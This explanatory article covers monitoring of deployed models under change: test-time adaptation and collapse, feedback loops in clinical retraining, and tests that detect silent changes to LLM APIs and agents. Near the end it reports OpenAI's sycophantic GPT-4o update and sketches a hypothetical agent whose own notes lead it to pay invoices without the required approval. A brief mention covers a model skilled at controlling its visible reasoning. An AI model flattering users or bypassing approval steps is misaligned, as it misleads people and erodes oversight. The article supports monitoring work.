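One method recreates both the data fault and the change in population on older data with known outcomes. It recreates the fault using the pipeline's logs, such as a flag that shows whether a lookup succeeded. If users' ages are now missing in 60% of records, it deletes ages from the old records at the same rate and fills the gaps the way the live system does. To recreate the change in population, it reweights the old records using only features that the fault did not touch. It then runs the model on the altered records and compares the predictions with the known outcomes. Repeating the test with one fault repaired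 shows how much that repair would help.

On the streaming data with missing values, recreating both changes estimated the model's accuracy with an average error of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for reweighting alone and 13.5 for assuming no change. Recreating both changes also gave the lowest error in most of the comparisons, though assuming no change gave a better estimate of F1 on a set of loan data.

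The researchers also followed the streaming model through twelve weeks with five simulated faults, while true outcomes arrived 37 days late. The most visible fault came in week 6, when the lookup of user profiles failed for many users, but repairing it would have helped little. A less obvious fault in how the system translated payment methods mattered more and should have been repaired first.

In week 8, the model's performance fell sharply and the method did not detect it. The share of users who left had nearly doubled in a week. The researchers could not establish why, but the faults were not the cause. The method reweights old records, so it cannot reproduce a new relation between behaviour and leaving. The experiments assumed that engineers had correctly identified the simulated faults. When the method accounted for only some of four simultaneous faults, its estimates were worse but still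 useful for choosing repairs.

In the earlier example, sicker patients and a faulty device could produce identical records of rising blood pressure. These logs distinguish the two cases by showing when the hospital installed a new device.

### Could an authentication system do the same?

A self-updating template describes the expected behaviour and also sets the standard for accepting a sample, so updating it changes both. The risk monitor separates the two by keeping the permitted error rate where the operator set it, however much the patients change. WATCH does something similar once reweighting begins, because it adjusts for the new inputs while comparing errors with a fixed set of cases with known outcomes. An authentication system could likewise let the template follow the owner's typing while holding the updated classifier to a fixed limit on false acceptances.

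False acceptances are hard to measure during use because a laptop requires a password only after it has rejected some typing, so the typing it accepts goes unverified. By contrast, a hospital that uses a model to flag patients at risk eventually finds out what happened both to the patients the model flagged and to those it classified as safe.

The two fields also differ in what counts as harmless. New patients are no problem for the hospital if the model predicts their outcomes well, but a new typist on someone else's laptop is always a problem, even if his typing matches the template. To estimate how often intruders match the template, a risk monitor for a laptop would have to ask for passwords during sessions that had raised no suspicion.

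## Models that adapt or are retrained in use

The risk monitor and WATCH assess models whose weights stay fixed after release. Some operators instead update the model, either with every batch of inputs or at intervals when new outcomes come in. In both cases the model can learn from its own earlier answers, as a self-updating template does.

### How Tent adapts a model

A widely copied method of test-time adaptation, which updates a model on unlabelled inputs, comes from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*. Tent trains the model to be more confident, as measured by the entropy of its predictions:

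*H* = −Σ *p*_c log *p*_c

Here *p*_c is the probability the model gives to class *c*. A prediction of 60% cat and 40% dog has an entropy of 0.67, one of 90% and 10% has 0.33, and one of 100% and 0% has zero. The reasoning is that confident predictions are more often right, so a model that becomes more confident may also become more accurate.

Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers. These rescale each internal feature *x* to *γ*(*x* − *μ*)/*σ* + *β*, where *μ* and *σ* are the feature's mean and standard deviation. For each batch, Tent first recalculates *μ* and *σ*, which can compensate for a change that affects every picture, such as a fogged lens. It then takes a gradient step on *γ* and *β*, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, to reduce the average entropy.

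On small photographs with severe added corruption, the unadapted model got 40.8% wrong. Recalculating *μ* and *σ* alone reduced this to 17.3%, and Tent reduced it to 14.3%, so most of the gain came from the recalculation. On a harder shift, where a model trained on handwritten digits had to classify photographed house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

The entropy step cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 60%, the step tends to raise that probability even if the picture shows a dog. Training on pseudo-labels does the same more directly, because it treats the model's own answers as correct. Wang and colleagues tested a version in which the model learned only from answers above a confidence threshold, and its error rate was 15.7%.

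This is self-update with an admission threshold. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes a later method, EATA, which likewise learns only from predictions whose entropy is below a set limit. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) reports that EATA's designers had found that learning from uncertain samples could make the model worse. Like a template's threshold, the limit tends to exclude the inputs that have changed most. An authentication system can ask for a password when its confidence is low, but a model that adapts this way is never given the correct labels.

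### Collapse

The easiest way to make a single prediction more confident is to give all the probability to the most likely class. Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by adjusting the same few parameters for a whole batch, but adapting to a batch can also push the model towards predicting the same class for every input.

Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 73% on 60 pictures and "dog" a probability of 73% on another 40, and adaptation can change only one number, a shift that favours "cat" on every picture. A small shift makes the model more confident about the 60 and less confident about the 40. On balance this lowers the average entropy, so adaptation increases the shift. Eventually the model labels all 100 pictures "cat". Any further shift then makes it more confident about every picture, and the entropy approaches its minimum.

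Tent can also raise *γ*, which makes both kinds of answer more confident, so this outcome is not inevitable. But over long periods many adapting models do end up giving only a few answers, or just one, whatever the input. Researchers call this collapse. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, measured it on long streams of photographs in which one kind of corruption gradually gives way to another. The table shows accuracy at three levels of difficulty:

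| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| Learn from confident predictions only | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| Also penalise changes to important weights (EATA) | 49.5% | 39.2% | 0.8% |
| Confident predictions only, reset at fixed intervals | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| Confident predictions only, with Lim and colleagues' resets | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |

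Adaptation helped a lot on the easy stream. On the hard stream, neither the confidence threshold nor the penalty on weight changes kept the model from doing worse than one that never adapted. A stronger network's accuracy on the hard stream fell from 14.8% without adaptation to 1.2% after it learned from its confident predictions.

Some methods take their pseudo-labels from a "teacher", a copy of the model whose weights are a slow average of the adapting model's. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) finds that newer methods of this kind also deteriorate over long streams, and on kinds of shift other than corruption, although the slow averaging should help for the same reason as a small step size.

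Resetting the model to its original weights removes accumulated errors, but also everything useful the model has learned. In one test by Lim and colleagues, accuracy fell from 36.9% to 34.0% at one transition under fixed-interval resets. Their method resets the model only when its answers become too concentrated, and often resets only the layers nearest the output. It averages the model's scores over a batch, turns the average into probabilities and calculates their entropy. This entropy is low in a collapsed model but stays high in a healthy one, which can be confident about each picture and still give varied answers across the batch.

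Without labels, a batch that really contains mostly cats looks the same as the start of a collapse. Lim and colleagues therefore compare each batch with an exponential average of earlier ones, so the standard adjusts if the stream itself becomes less varied. This moving reference does not hide a gradual collapse, because the method resets as soon as concentration exceeds the average by any amount, and the average always lags behind a steady rise. The exception is the period after each reset, when the average starts from a deliberately high value.

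The drawback is many unnecessary resets. In a test on one stream, Lim and colleagues found that a lower threshold improved accuracy even though it caused more of them. A lower threshold would be harder to use in an authentication system, where each false alarm interrupts someone.

### A fixed standard for a changing model

Resets may prevent collapse, but they don't measure how often the model is wrong. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) extend the sequential risk monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas to models that change after every batch and receive no labels. The monitor compares the average risk of the adapted versions, each judged on the batch it handled, with a fixed standard. That standard is the original model's risk on the original kind of data, plus a tolerance.

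Because it has no labels, the monitor uses uncertainty in place of the loss. Uncertainty here is 1 minus the highest class probability, so a model that gives its answer 70% has an uncertainty of 30%. The monitor flags each prediction whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The error rate is then

share flagged − share flagged but right + share unflagged but wrong

The monitor can observe only the first of these. It estimates the second from 1,000 labelled cases from before release and leaves out the third, so the result is a lower bound on the error rate.

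Suppose the original model got 200 of those 1,000 cases wrong, and the monitor flagged 220 cases, including 60 that the model had got right. In use, the monitor flags 45% of new predictions. The error rate is then at least 45 − 6 = 39%, before allowing for sampling error. The formula used earlier for the hospital's model gives an upper bound of 24.3% on the original error rate, so with a tolerance of 5 points the alarm level is 29.3%. The monitor raises an alarm once there are enough cases to bring the sampling allowance below 9.7 points, the difference between 39% and 29.3%.

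A fixed uncertainty threshold would fail here because adaptation changes the scale of the model's uncertainty. Suppose the original model's uncertainty was typically 50% when it was wrong and 10% when it was right, and the threshold was 30%. Tent then makes the model more confident, so its uncertainty drops to about 20% on wrong answers and 2% on right ones. The old threshold now flags almost nothing, and the estimated error rate falls to zero or below, even if the model makes at least as many mistakes as before.

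Schirmer and colleagues therefore run every adapted version on the same 1,000 labelled cases and choose the threshold that best separates that version's right answers from its wrong ones. In the example, that might be 10%. The threshold can change with each version, but it is always set using true labels. The earlier alarm threshold followed recent scores without checking them against labels, so it adjusted to an intruder.

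The researchers tested four adaptation methods, including Tent, and allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm:

| Stream | What happened to the error rate | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | Stayed within the limit | No alarm |
| Photographs with severe noise | Exceeded the limit at once | Alarm in under 25 steps |
| School portraits from later years | Exceeded the limit | Alarm |
| Satellite images from later years | Rose but stayed within the limit | No alarm |

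In a separate test with gradually increasing noise, the alarm came only slightly later than one from a monitor that had every true label. A cruder monitor, which treated uncertainty as the loss, missed the problem in all but one case. Using 100 labelled cases instead of 1,000 made little difference, except that it slightly delayed the alarm when the noise increased gradually.

The monitor also detected collapse. The researchers caused one by running Tent with a very high learning rate on mildly corrupted photographs. Within a few steps the model put every picture in the same class, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards. This is reassuring because a collapsed model can be confidently wrong. The monitor probably succeeded because of the labelled cases. A collapsed model gets nearly all of them wrong too, so the best threshold flags nearly everything. An operator who kept such a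 set could detect this kind of collapse more simply by checking each version's error rate on it.

The method failed with techniques that adapt only the network's last layer. These store a typical example, or prototype, of each class and rescale it at every step. Schirmer and colleagues think this made the model about equally uncertain of everything at first, so uncertainty no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. The estimated error rate was far too low, and the monitor raised no alarm even under severe corruption. Replacing uncertainty with the distance to the nearest prototype gave a much closer estimate. An operator therefore has to choose a substitute for the loss that suits the adaptation method, and might discover a poor choice only after a missed alarm.

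The guarantee against false alarms assumes that, on average over the stream, the share of predictions the monitor flags wrongly is no higher than the share it flagged wrongly before release plus the share of errors it now misses. Otherwise the "lower bound" can be higher than the true error rate. The researchers had true labels for their test streams and found that this assumption nearly always held for adapted models after a short warm-up. An operator without labels for new cases cannot check it.

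Even when the assumption holds, the monitor can miss a concept shift, because the model may be wrong more often but just as confident as before. The monitor leaves out the term that contains these confident errors, so its bound remains valid but is too low to trigger an alarm.

A few true labels would help with this, as in the method by Zhang and colleagues. In their experiment with noisy photographs, the alarm came about as early when the monitored model guessed the missing labels as when a second model guessed them.

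### When the same errors drive adaptation and monitoring

Some models receive true outcomes soon after each prediction. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) tested using these outcomes for both adaptation and monitoring, with forecasts of quantities such as electricity use, traffic and weather. A frozen model predicted the next 96 time steps, and a small adapter corrected its forecasts using recent errors. A betting test like the one in WATCH monitored the same errors.

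In one experiment, the researchers introduced a lasting change and looked for alarms over the next 960 steps. A monitor that used the frozen model's errors raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs, and in none of the matching runs without a change. When the same kind of monitor used the adapted model's errors, it raised no alarms in the 45 runs. The adapter had adjusted to the change within 96 steps, while the frozen model's error scores were still 14 to 17 times their usual level after 2,000 steps.

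This is masking in a deployed forecasting system, though whether it does harm depends on the monitor's purpose. If the corrected forecasts are accurate, the masking does no harm to an operator who cares only about accuracy, but an operator who needs to know that a meter has broken gets no warning.

The betting test also raised alarms when nothing harmful had happened. Its guarantee holds only if the order of the scores does not matter, but two forecasts made one step apart share 95 of their 96 target values. One unusual value therefore affects 96 scores in a row, and the test can respond as it would to a lasting change. In simulations without change, the test raised a false alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when forecasts shared no target values, and in 58 or 59 when the targets overlapped. On the real data, all 135 runs without an added disturbance produced at least one alarm.

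False alarms did harm because each one partly reset the adapter. In the weather data, these resets turned a brief disturbance into runaway errors for two of the three forecasting models. When true values arrived with realistic delays, the adapter's forecasts were also worse than the frozen model's in 29 of 30 comparisons. Han and colleagues tested mainly one adapter on five datasets, so other adapters may do better. But overlapping targets would affect any monitor that scores such forecasts at every step.

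### When retraining helps

Operators of clinical models more often retrain them on a schedule, using recorded outcomes. This avoids pseudo-labels and often works well. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* followed a model over six years of emergency department data. The model's average AUC (the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who was admitted above one who was not) was 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three. However, the records were historical, so the model's predictions could not have influenced who was admitted.

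A model's predictions can change the outcomes it is later retrained on. Take the earlier example in which the readmission model flags 100 patients, nurses visit them all, and 20 return to hospital instead of 40. A model retrained on these records estimates the risk for such patients at 20%. If the hospital sends nurses only to patients above 30%, it stops the visits, and 40 of the next 100 return. After the next retraining, the model flags such patients again. Each version correctly describes the records it was trained on, but every second version leads the hospital to stop visiting patients who need help.

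*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) makes the same point about EuroSCORE2, a heart-risk score. Doctors treating today's patients have seen the old score and may have acted on it, so a new score fitted to those patients would estimate a risk that includes the effects of any such action. Doctors would be misled if they read the new score as the risk to a patient whose doctor had no score to act on.

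Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated the effect with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two US hospital systems. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. Specificity here is the share of survivors whom the model correctly does not flag, so the retrained model gave more false warnings. This is probably because patients saved by a warning were recorded as survivors even though they resembled patients who die, which made the two groups harder to separate.

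Using one model can also spoil the training data for another. A new model for predicting deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when the hospital had already been using a model for predicting kidney injury. Treatment that prevents kidney injury can also prevent a later death, so use of the first model had changed the data used to train the second.

### When a false warning comes true

A wrong prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that wrongly predicts that a patient will die. Doctors trust it and give palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The false warning is then recorded as correct, much as a self-updating template records an accepted intruder as the owner.

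They simulated this with 31,269 intensive-care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model predicted death for a patient who had survived, they changed the recorded outcome to death. After each retraining, they reset the warning threshold to return the false positive rate to 20%, but they had to calculate that rate from records that included the altered outcomes.

A simplified calculation shows why this fails. Among 1,000 patients, 900 would survive, and the first model wrongly flags 180 of them. All 180 are recorded as deaths, which leaves 720 recorded survivors. If the next model still flags the 180, and the hospital sets the threshold so that it also flags 20% of the 720, another 144 patients are wrongly flagged. The true false positive rate is now 324 out of 900, or 36%, although the rate calculated from the records is 20%. After another round, the true rate is 49%. The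 measured rate stays at 20% because the hospital uses the corrupted labels to set the threshold.

In the simulation, false positives also rose steadily when doctors followed every prediction, and much more slowly when doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement. The AUC of one model stayed almost flat because the patients' ranking hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the rise in false positives.

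The choice of training data also mattered. Retraining on the past year alone was among the worst rules, and small updates on only the latest batch were the worst of all. Using all the data, including the original training set, limited the damage. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) reports a similar finding. In the earlier typing result, by contrast, a sliding window did better than a growing one. Recent data best represents a patient population that changes independently of the model, but it is also the data the model has influenced most.

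Adam and colleagues found that random forests updated under this loop did worse than one that had gone two decades without an update. Without the loop, updating was clearly better. The comparison under the loop is imperfect, because they appear to have scored the updated forests against the altered outcomes.

Removing every patient the model had flagged from the training data worked almost as well as removing exactly those with false labels. Removing only the flagged patients the model was least confident about did worse than removing cases at random. Confidence is a poor guide here because it comes from the model that caused the errors.

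### What the measured accuracy can still reveal

The two loops have opposite effects on the records:

| Effect of the warning | What the records show | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents the event | A correct warning looks false | Falls, though the model may be helping |
| Brings the event about | A false warning looks correct | Stays level or rises, though the model does harm |

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines the second case mathematically and shows that a model can remain accurate after deployment while its use harms patients. It also finds that a decline in how well a model separates patients may be a sign that the model is helping them. A monitor that raises an alarm only when accuracy falls could therefore stop a helpful model and leave a harmful one in use.

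A sudden improvement can also be a warning sign. Adam and colleagues suggest checking whether the model flags a larger share of recorded deaths after deployment than before. In the simplified example, suppose the model originally flagged 60 of the 100 patients who died, or 60%. If the 180 false warnings are also counted as deaths, it appears to have flagged 240 of 280, or 86%. A real improvement would also raise the share, so the hospital would still have to review individual cases.

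When a model's warnings lead to treatment that prevents the predicted event, the records can make the model look less accurate than it is. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this with a model whose real accuracy never changed. When its warnings raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the share of events it had warned about looked roughly 40% lower than it really was, and the share of warnings that were right looked about 65% lower.

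They correct for this by estimating what would have happened without the model:

true share of correct warnings = observed share − (change in the overall event rate caused by the model) / (share of patients flagged)

Suppose the 100 patients the readmission model flagged were 10% of the 1,000 discharged. The visits prevented 20 returns, which lowered the overall return rate by 2 percentage points. The observed share of correct warnings is 20%. Adding back the prevented returns gives 20% + 2%/10% = 40%, the share that would have been correct without the visits.

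The correction recovered the true figures in simulations, but it requires the hospital to know how well the treatment works. The hospital cannot learn this by simply comparing treated and untreated patients, because doctors treat those who seem most ill. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether the records include every factor that influenced the doctors. The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its warnings.

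A hospital could avoid these assumptions by withholding the model's output for randomly chosen patients, whose records would show what happens without it. But once doctors rely on the warnings, withholding them may put those patients at risk.

Evidence from working systems supports parts of this chain. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* cites preliminary results of a randomised trial in which an early-warning system reduced deaths by 35.6%, so warnings can change the outcomes that later models learn from. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes how developers in Scotland had to build a new version of a national score for emergency admissions while family doctors could already see the previous version and act on it. Neither case shows how much accuracy a working model loses when engineers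 retrain it on such records, so estimates of that loss still come from simulations.

Vaid recommends that health systems start recording which patients a model's predictions have affected, according to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*. Engineers could then leave those patients out of the training data, but they would lose recent examples of the people with the highest predicted risk and would have to rely on older records of them.

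## Language models and agents whose behaviour may change

Engineers who retrain a hospital's model know when they replaced it, but people who use a large language model often don't know when it has changed. They reach it through an API, an interface for sending requests and receiving answers over the internet, and the provider can change the system behind it without telling anyone. Continuous authentication checks whether the person using a device is still the same user. The equivalent check here is whether the system that answers today is the one its users tested.

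That system's answers depend on the model's weights, on settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word, and on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider puts before each user's message. An unauthorised change to the settings or the system prompt is the closest equivalent to a hijacked session. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. Grok's developers blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

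### Where the comparison with a person fails

A model with fixed weights does not change over time, unlike the password typists described earlier, who became harder to recognise within seven weeks. Its knowledge goes out of date and its users may start asking about other things, but the same request under the same settings should still produce the same range of answers.

A tester can also repeat a test exactly, because a model without memory treats the 250th request like the first, whereas someone who types a password 250 times gets better at it. If the provider keeps an old version, people can give it tests devised after its release. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives the example of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, the working that many models produce before an answer. Nobody knew this when Google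 released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

The same example shows why a match with past behaviour is weaker evidence for a model than for a person. A laptop's owner is allowed to use the laptop, so it is enough to establish that she is the one typing. A model that behaves exactly as it did in testing still has every flaw the tests missed. Conversely, a new version may fail to match because its developer has made it safer.

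Even an unchanged model gives varying answers to the same prompt. Most of the variation comes from random sampling, but the arithmetic also changes slightly with the type of chip and with the other requests the server processes in the same batch. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks in August 2025. The probabilities it gave to possible first words fluctuated around a steady average.

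A monitor of a fixed model has an advantage over a monitor of typing. A typist's average hold time can drift for harmless reasons, so the template has to follow it. If a model's weights, settings and inputs are all fixed, its average behaviour should not drift, and a shift larger than the usual noise means that something has changed. The cause may be harmless, such as a change of chips, but somebody should find it before the monitor accepts the new behaviour as normal. The inputs have to be exactly the same each time, though, and a system prompt that contains today's date changes them every day.

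### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

A provider can check that its model's weights are unchanged by comparing files. Outsiders see only the model's answers, so they must decide whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) provides a statistical test for this.

The test sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the API, or to the API at two different times. It measures the similarity of two answers to a prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). Then it calculates

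difference = (average similarity within set A) + (average similarity within set B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

Suppose answers from the trusted copy agree with one another at 12 of 50 positions on average, answers from the API agree with one another at 14, and answers from the copy agree with answers from the API at 9. The difference is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the difference would be close to zero. To test whether a difference of 8 is larger than chance would produce, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the difference after each shuffle.

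With 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt from each of the two versions being compared, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, at a false alarm rate of 5%. The alterations were watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text, and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. The test was much less likely to detect a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers alone. It usually detected extra training, even when the new training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This suggests that testers do not need to guess which subject a change concerns.

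Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint was one of four Llama models served by one company. They compared each endpoint's answers with those from the weights Meta had published, and the distribution of answers differed for 11 endpoints. One company's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another developer's model, did. The true number of altered endpoints may be higher, because the researchers lowered the false alarm rate to 1% and compared the answers as plain text, which made the test less sensitive.

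A later method, which *DiFR* (2025) summarises, needs only one answer per prompt from the API. It draws about 100 answers from a trusted copy of the model and ranks the API's answer among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, much like the p-values in WATCH. The tester has to run the copy, so the method can't be used on models whose developers keep the weights secret.

Chauvin and colleagues made the test far cheaper by using log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens. Some APIs return these for the five to twenty most likely tokens. The tester sends the letter "x" ten times, requests one token of output each time, and averages each returned token's log probability across the requests. If three tokens averaged −0.4, −1.5 and −2.9 last month and −0.5, −1.3 and −3.2 today, the absolute differences are 0.1, 0.2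 and 0.3, and their average, 0.2, is the test statistic. The tester again uses shuffling to check whether the statistic is larger than chance would produce.

The comparison of methods used 58 altered versions of each of five open models, some with only one step of extra training. The AUC measures how well a method ranks altered models above unaltered ones, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The cost is for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

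| Method | Answers per check | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' test | 250 | 0.670 | $146 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 1,000 | 0.878 | $332 |
| Log probabilities | 10 | 0.915 | $0.14 |

In its own paper, the older test nearly always detected the substitution of a different model. It did worse here because many of the alterations were tiny. The main limitation of the cheap method is that only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

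*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limitation by using prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero a model should always return the most likely token, but in a tie the output varies between the two because of small hardware variations. Nearly any change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time.

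Suppose a tester has five prompts on which a model is equally likely to give either of two tokens, and sends each prompt three times. An unchanged model gives the same token all three times with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4, so the chance that this happens on all five prompts is about 1 in 1,000. If it happens, the model has probably changed. In experiments, 15 answers per check gave an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best earlier method that used only the text of the answers reached 0.88 at $67 a year, and 0.61 at the same cost as the new method. The new method needs prompts with such ties, which the researchers found on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched.

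### What the tests found on commercial endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues ran the log-probability test every hour on 189 endpoints for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected models with openly published weights, where users might expect the most stability. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. The 37 changes are therefore not independently confirmed, and the test cannot distinguish a new model from new chips.

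On this data, they compared each day's answers with the previous day's and raised an alarm only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This works well for a sudden switch but, like other methods with a moving reference, can miss a gradual one. Suppose a provider moves 2% of its traffic to a new model each day, and the two models' log probabilities differ by 5 on average. Consecutive days then differ by only 0.1, so this rule raises no alarm during the whole move. A comparison with the first day would pass 1.0 after ten days.

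The later study used a frozen reference of 50 answers per prompt and checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. It counted a change only if the answers had stayed close to the reference for at least four days and then stayed away from it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one case, in which the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one.

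These tests react to any change, including harmless ones, so an alarm should lead to an investigation rather than an automatic shutdown. They also cannot detect a fault that was already there when the tester collected the reference.

### When only some requests go wrong

Continuous authentication monitors one person at a keyboard, but a provider runs many copies of a model, and a fault may affect only a few of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how this happened in August and September 2025, when the systems that serve its Claude models had three overlapping faults. The company says that these faults alone caused the problems users had reported, and that it never lowers quality to cope with demand.

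The first fault began on 5 August, when the system sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change to how the company distributed traffic made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

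The second fault, from 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third was in the compiler, the software that translates the code for the chips. In December 2024 engineers had noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most probable token, and had added a workaround, which also hid this deeper fault. They removed the workaround in late August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed the compiler fault.

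Users began to complain in early August, but the first complaints looked like normal variation, so Anthropic did not start investigating until late August. Its benchmarks did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations.

Noise can hide such a fault. Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly, and a faulty server lowers its accuracy by 20 percentage points. If 0.8% of questions reach the faulty server, average accuracy falls by 0.16 points, while the standard error of the measurement is about 1.3 points. If 16% reach it, average accuracy falls by 3.2 points, which is large enough to notice. An outside test of ten requests would probably have missed the fault too, because with 0.8% of requests affected, it had only an 8% chance of reaching a faulty server.

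Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite this case as degradation that went unnoticed for weeks although it affected 16% of requests at its peak. The share was far smaller for most of those weeks, so this description makes the checks look worse than they were. Anthropic fixed the routing fault four days after the peak. It has since developed more sensitive evaluations, and it planned to run them continuously on the systems that serve users, where misrouted requests would show up.

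### An update that passed because users liked it

OpenAI's checks failed to detect sycophancy in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, even though it affected everyone who used the new version. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, decided within two days that the behaviour was unacceptable, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

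Before the release, the standard evaluations looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small share of users and compares the results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, and the company released the model based on the evaluations and the A/B test. It later called this the wrong decision.

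The A/B test was not an independent check. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Its A/B tests use the same kind of ratings, along with direct preferences and usage patterns. If training makes a model more agreeable because agreeable answers get more thumbs up, the change will look like an improvement in a test that counts thumbs up. The testers' impressions did not depend on these ratings, which is a reason to give them more weight even though they were vague.

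A test of whether the API still served the same model would have detected the update on the first day. But if someone had collected a new reference after the release, the test would have shown a perfect match for as long as the flattery continued.

Small changes can also add up over successive updates. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Suppose reviewers accept an update if the share of conversations in which the model flatters users rises by at most 3 percentage points from the previous version. Five updates could then add 15 points while passing every review. Comparing the latest version with the first would show the total increase.

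### Agents that change through memory

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps, for example by editing files or running programs. Many agents keep a record of earlier steps, and some keep notes between sessions, so their behaviour can change while the model's weights stay the same.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an agent that lost the record of its own reasoning. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can take into account why it made each edit. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug caused the software to keep deleting it at every later turn of that session. The agent kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users complained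 that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by the company's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, so a short test in a new session could not have triggered it. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce, and finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

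Two other changes in the same weeks also left the model's weights unchanged. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, and Anthropic reversed it after complaints. The other added an instruction to the system prompt to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem with this instruction, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. The API was unaffected throughout, so the API tests described above would have correctly shown a match while the agent got worse. To detect such changes, evaluators have to test the whole agent, including its prompts, its tools and a realistic history.

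Notes that an agent writes for itself are more like a self-updating template. Suppose an office agent asks for approval before it pays an invoice, and a manager approves a small invoice without looking at it. The agent notes that small invoices need no approval. It pays the next one without asking, nobody objects, and it adds a note that this worked. Each note makes the next unapproved payment more likely, as each accepted sample from an intruder makes the next one easier to accept. A test that starts with an empty memory would miss this change, because without the notes the agent would always ask.

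An operator can rerun a model with different memories, which is impossible with a person. If the operator saves dated copies of the agent's memory, it can give the same model the same invoice with today's notes, last month's notes and no notes. If the agent skips the approval only with today's notes, something it wrote in the past month is the cause, and the operator can restore the older copy. OpenAI mentions a milder effect in ChatGPT, where stored information about a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, although the company had no evidence that it did so in general.

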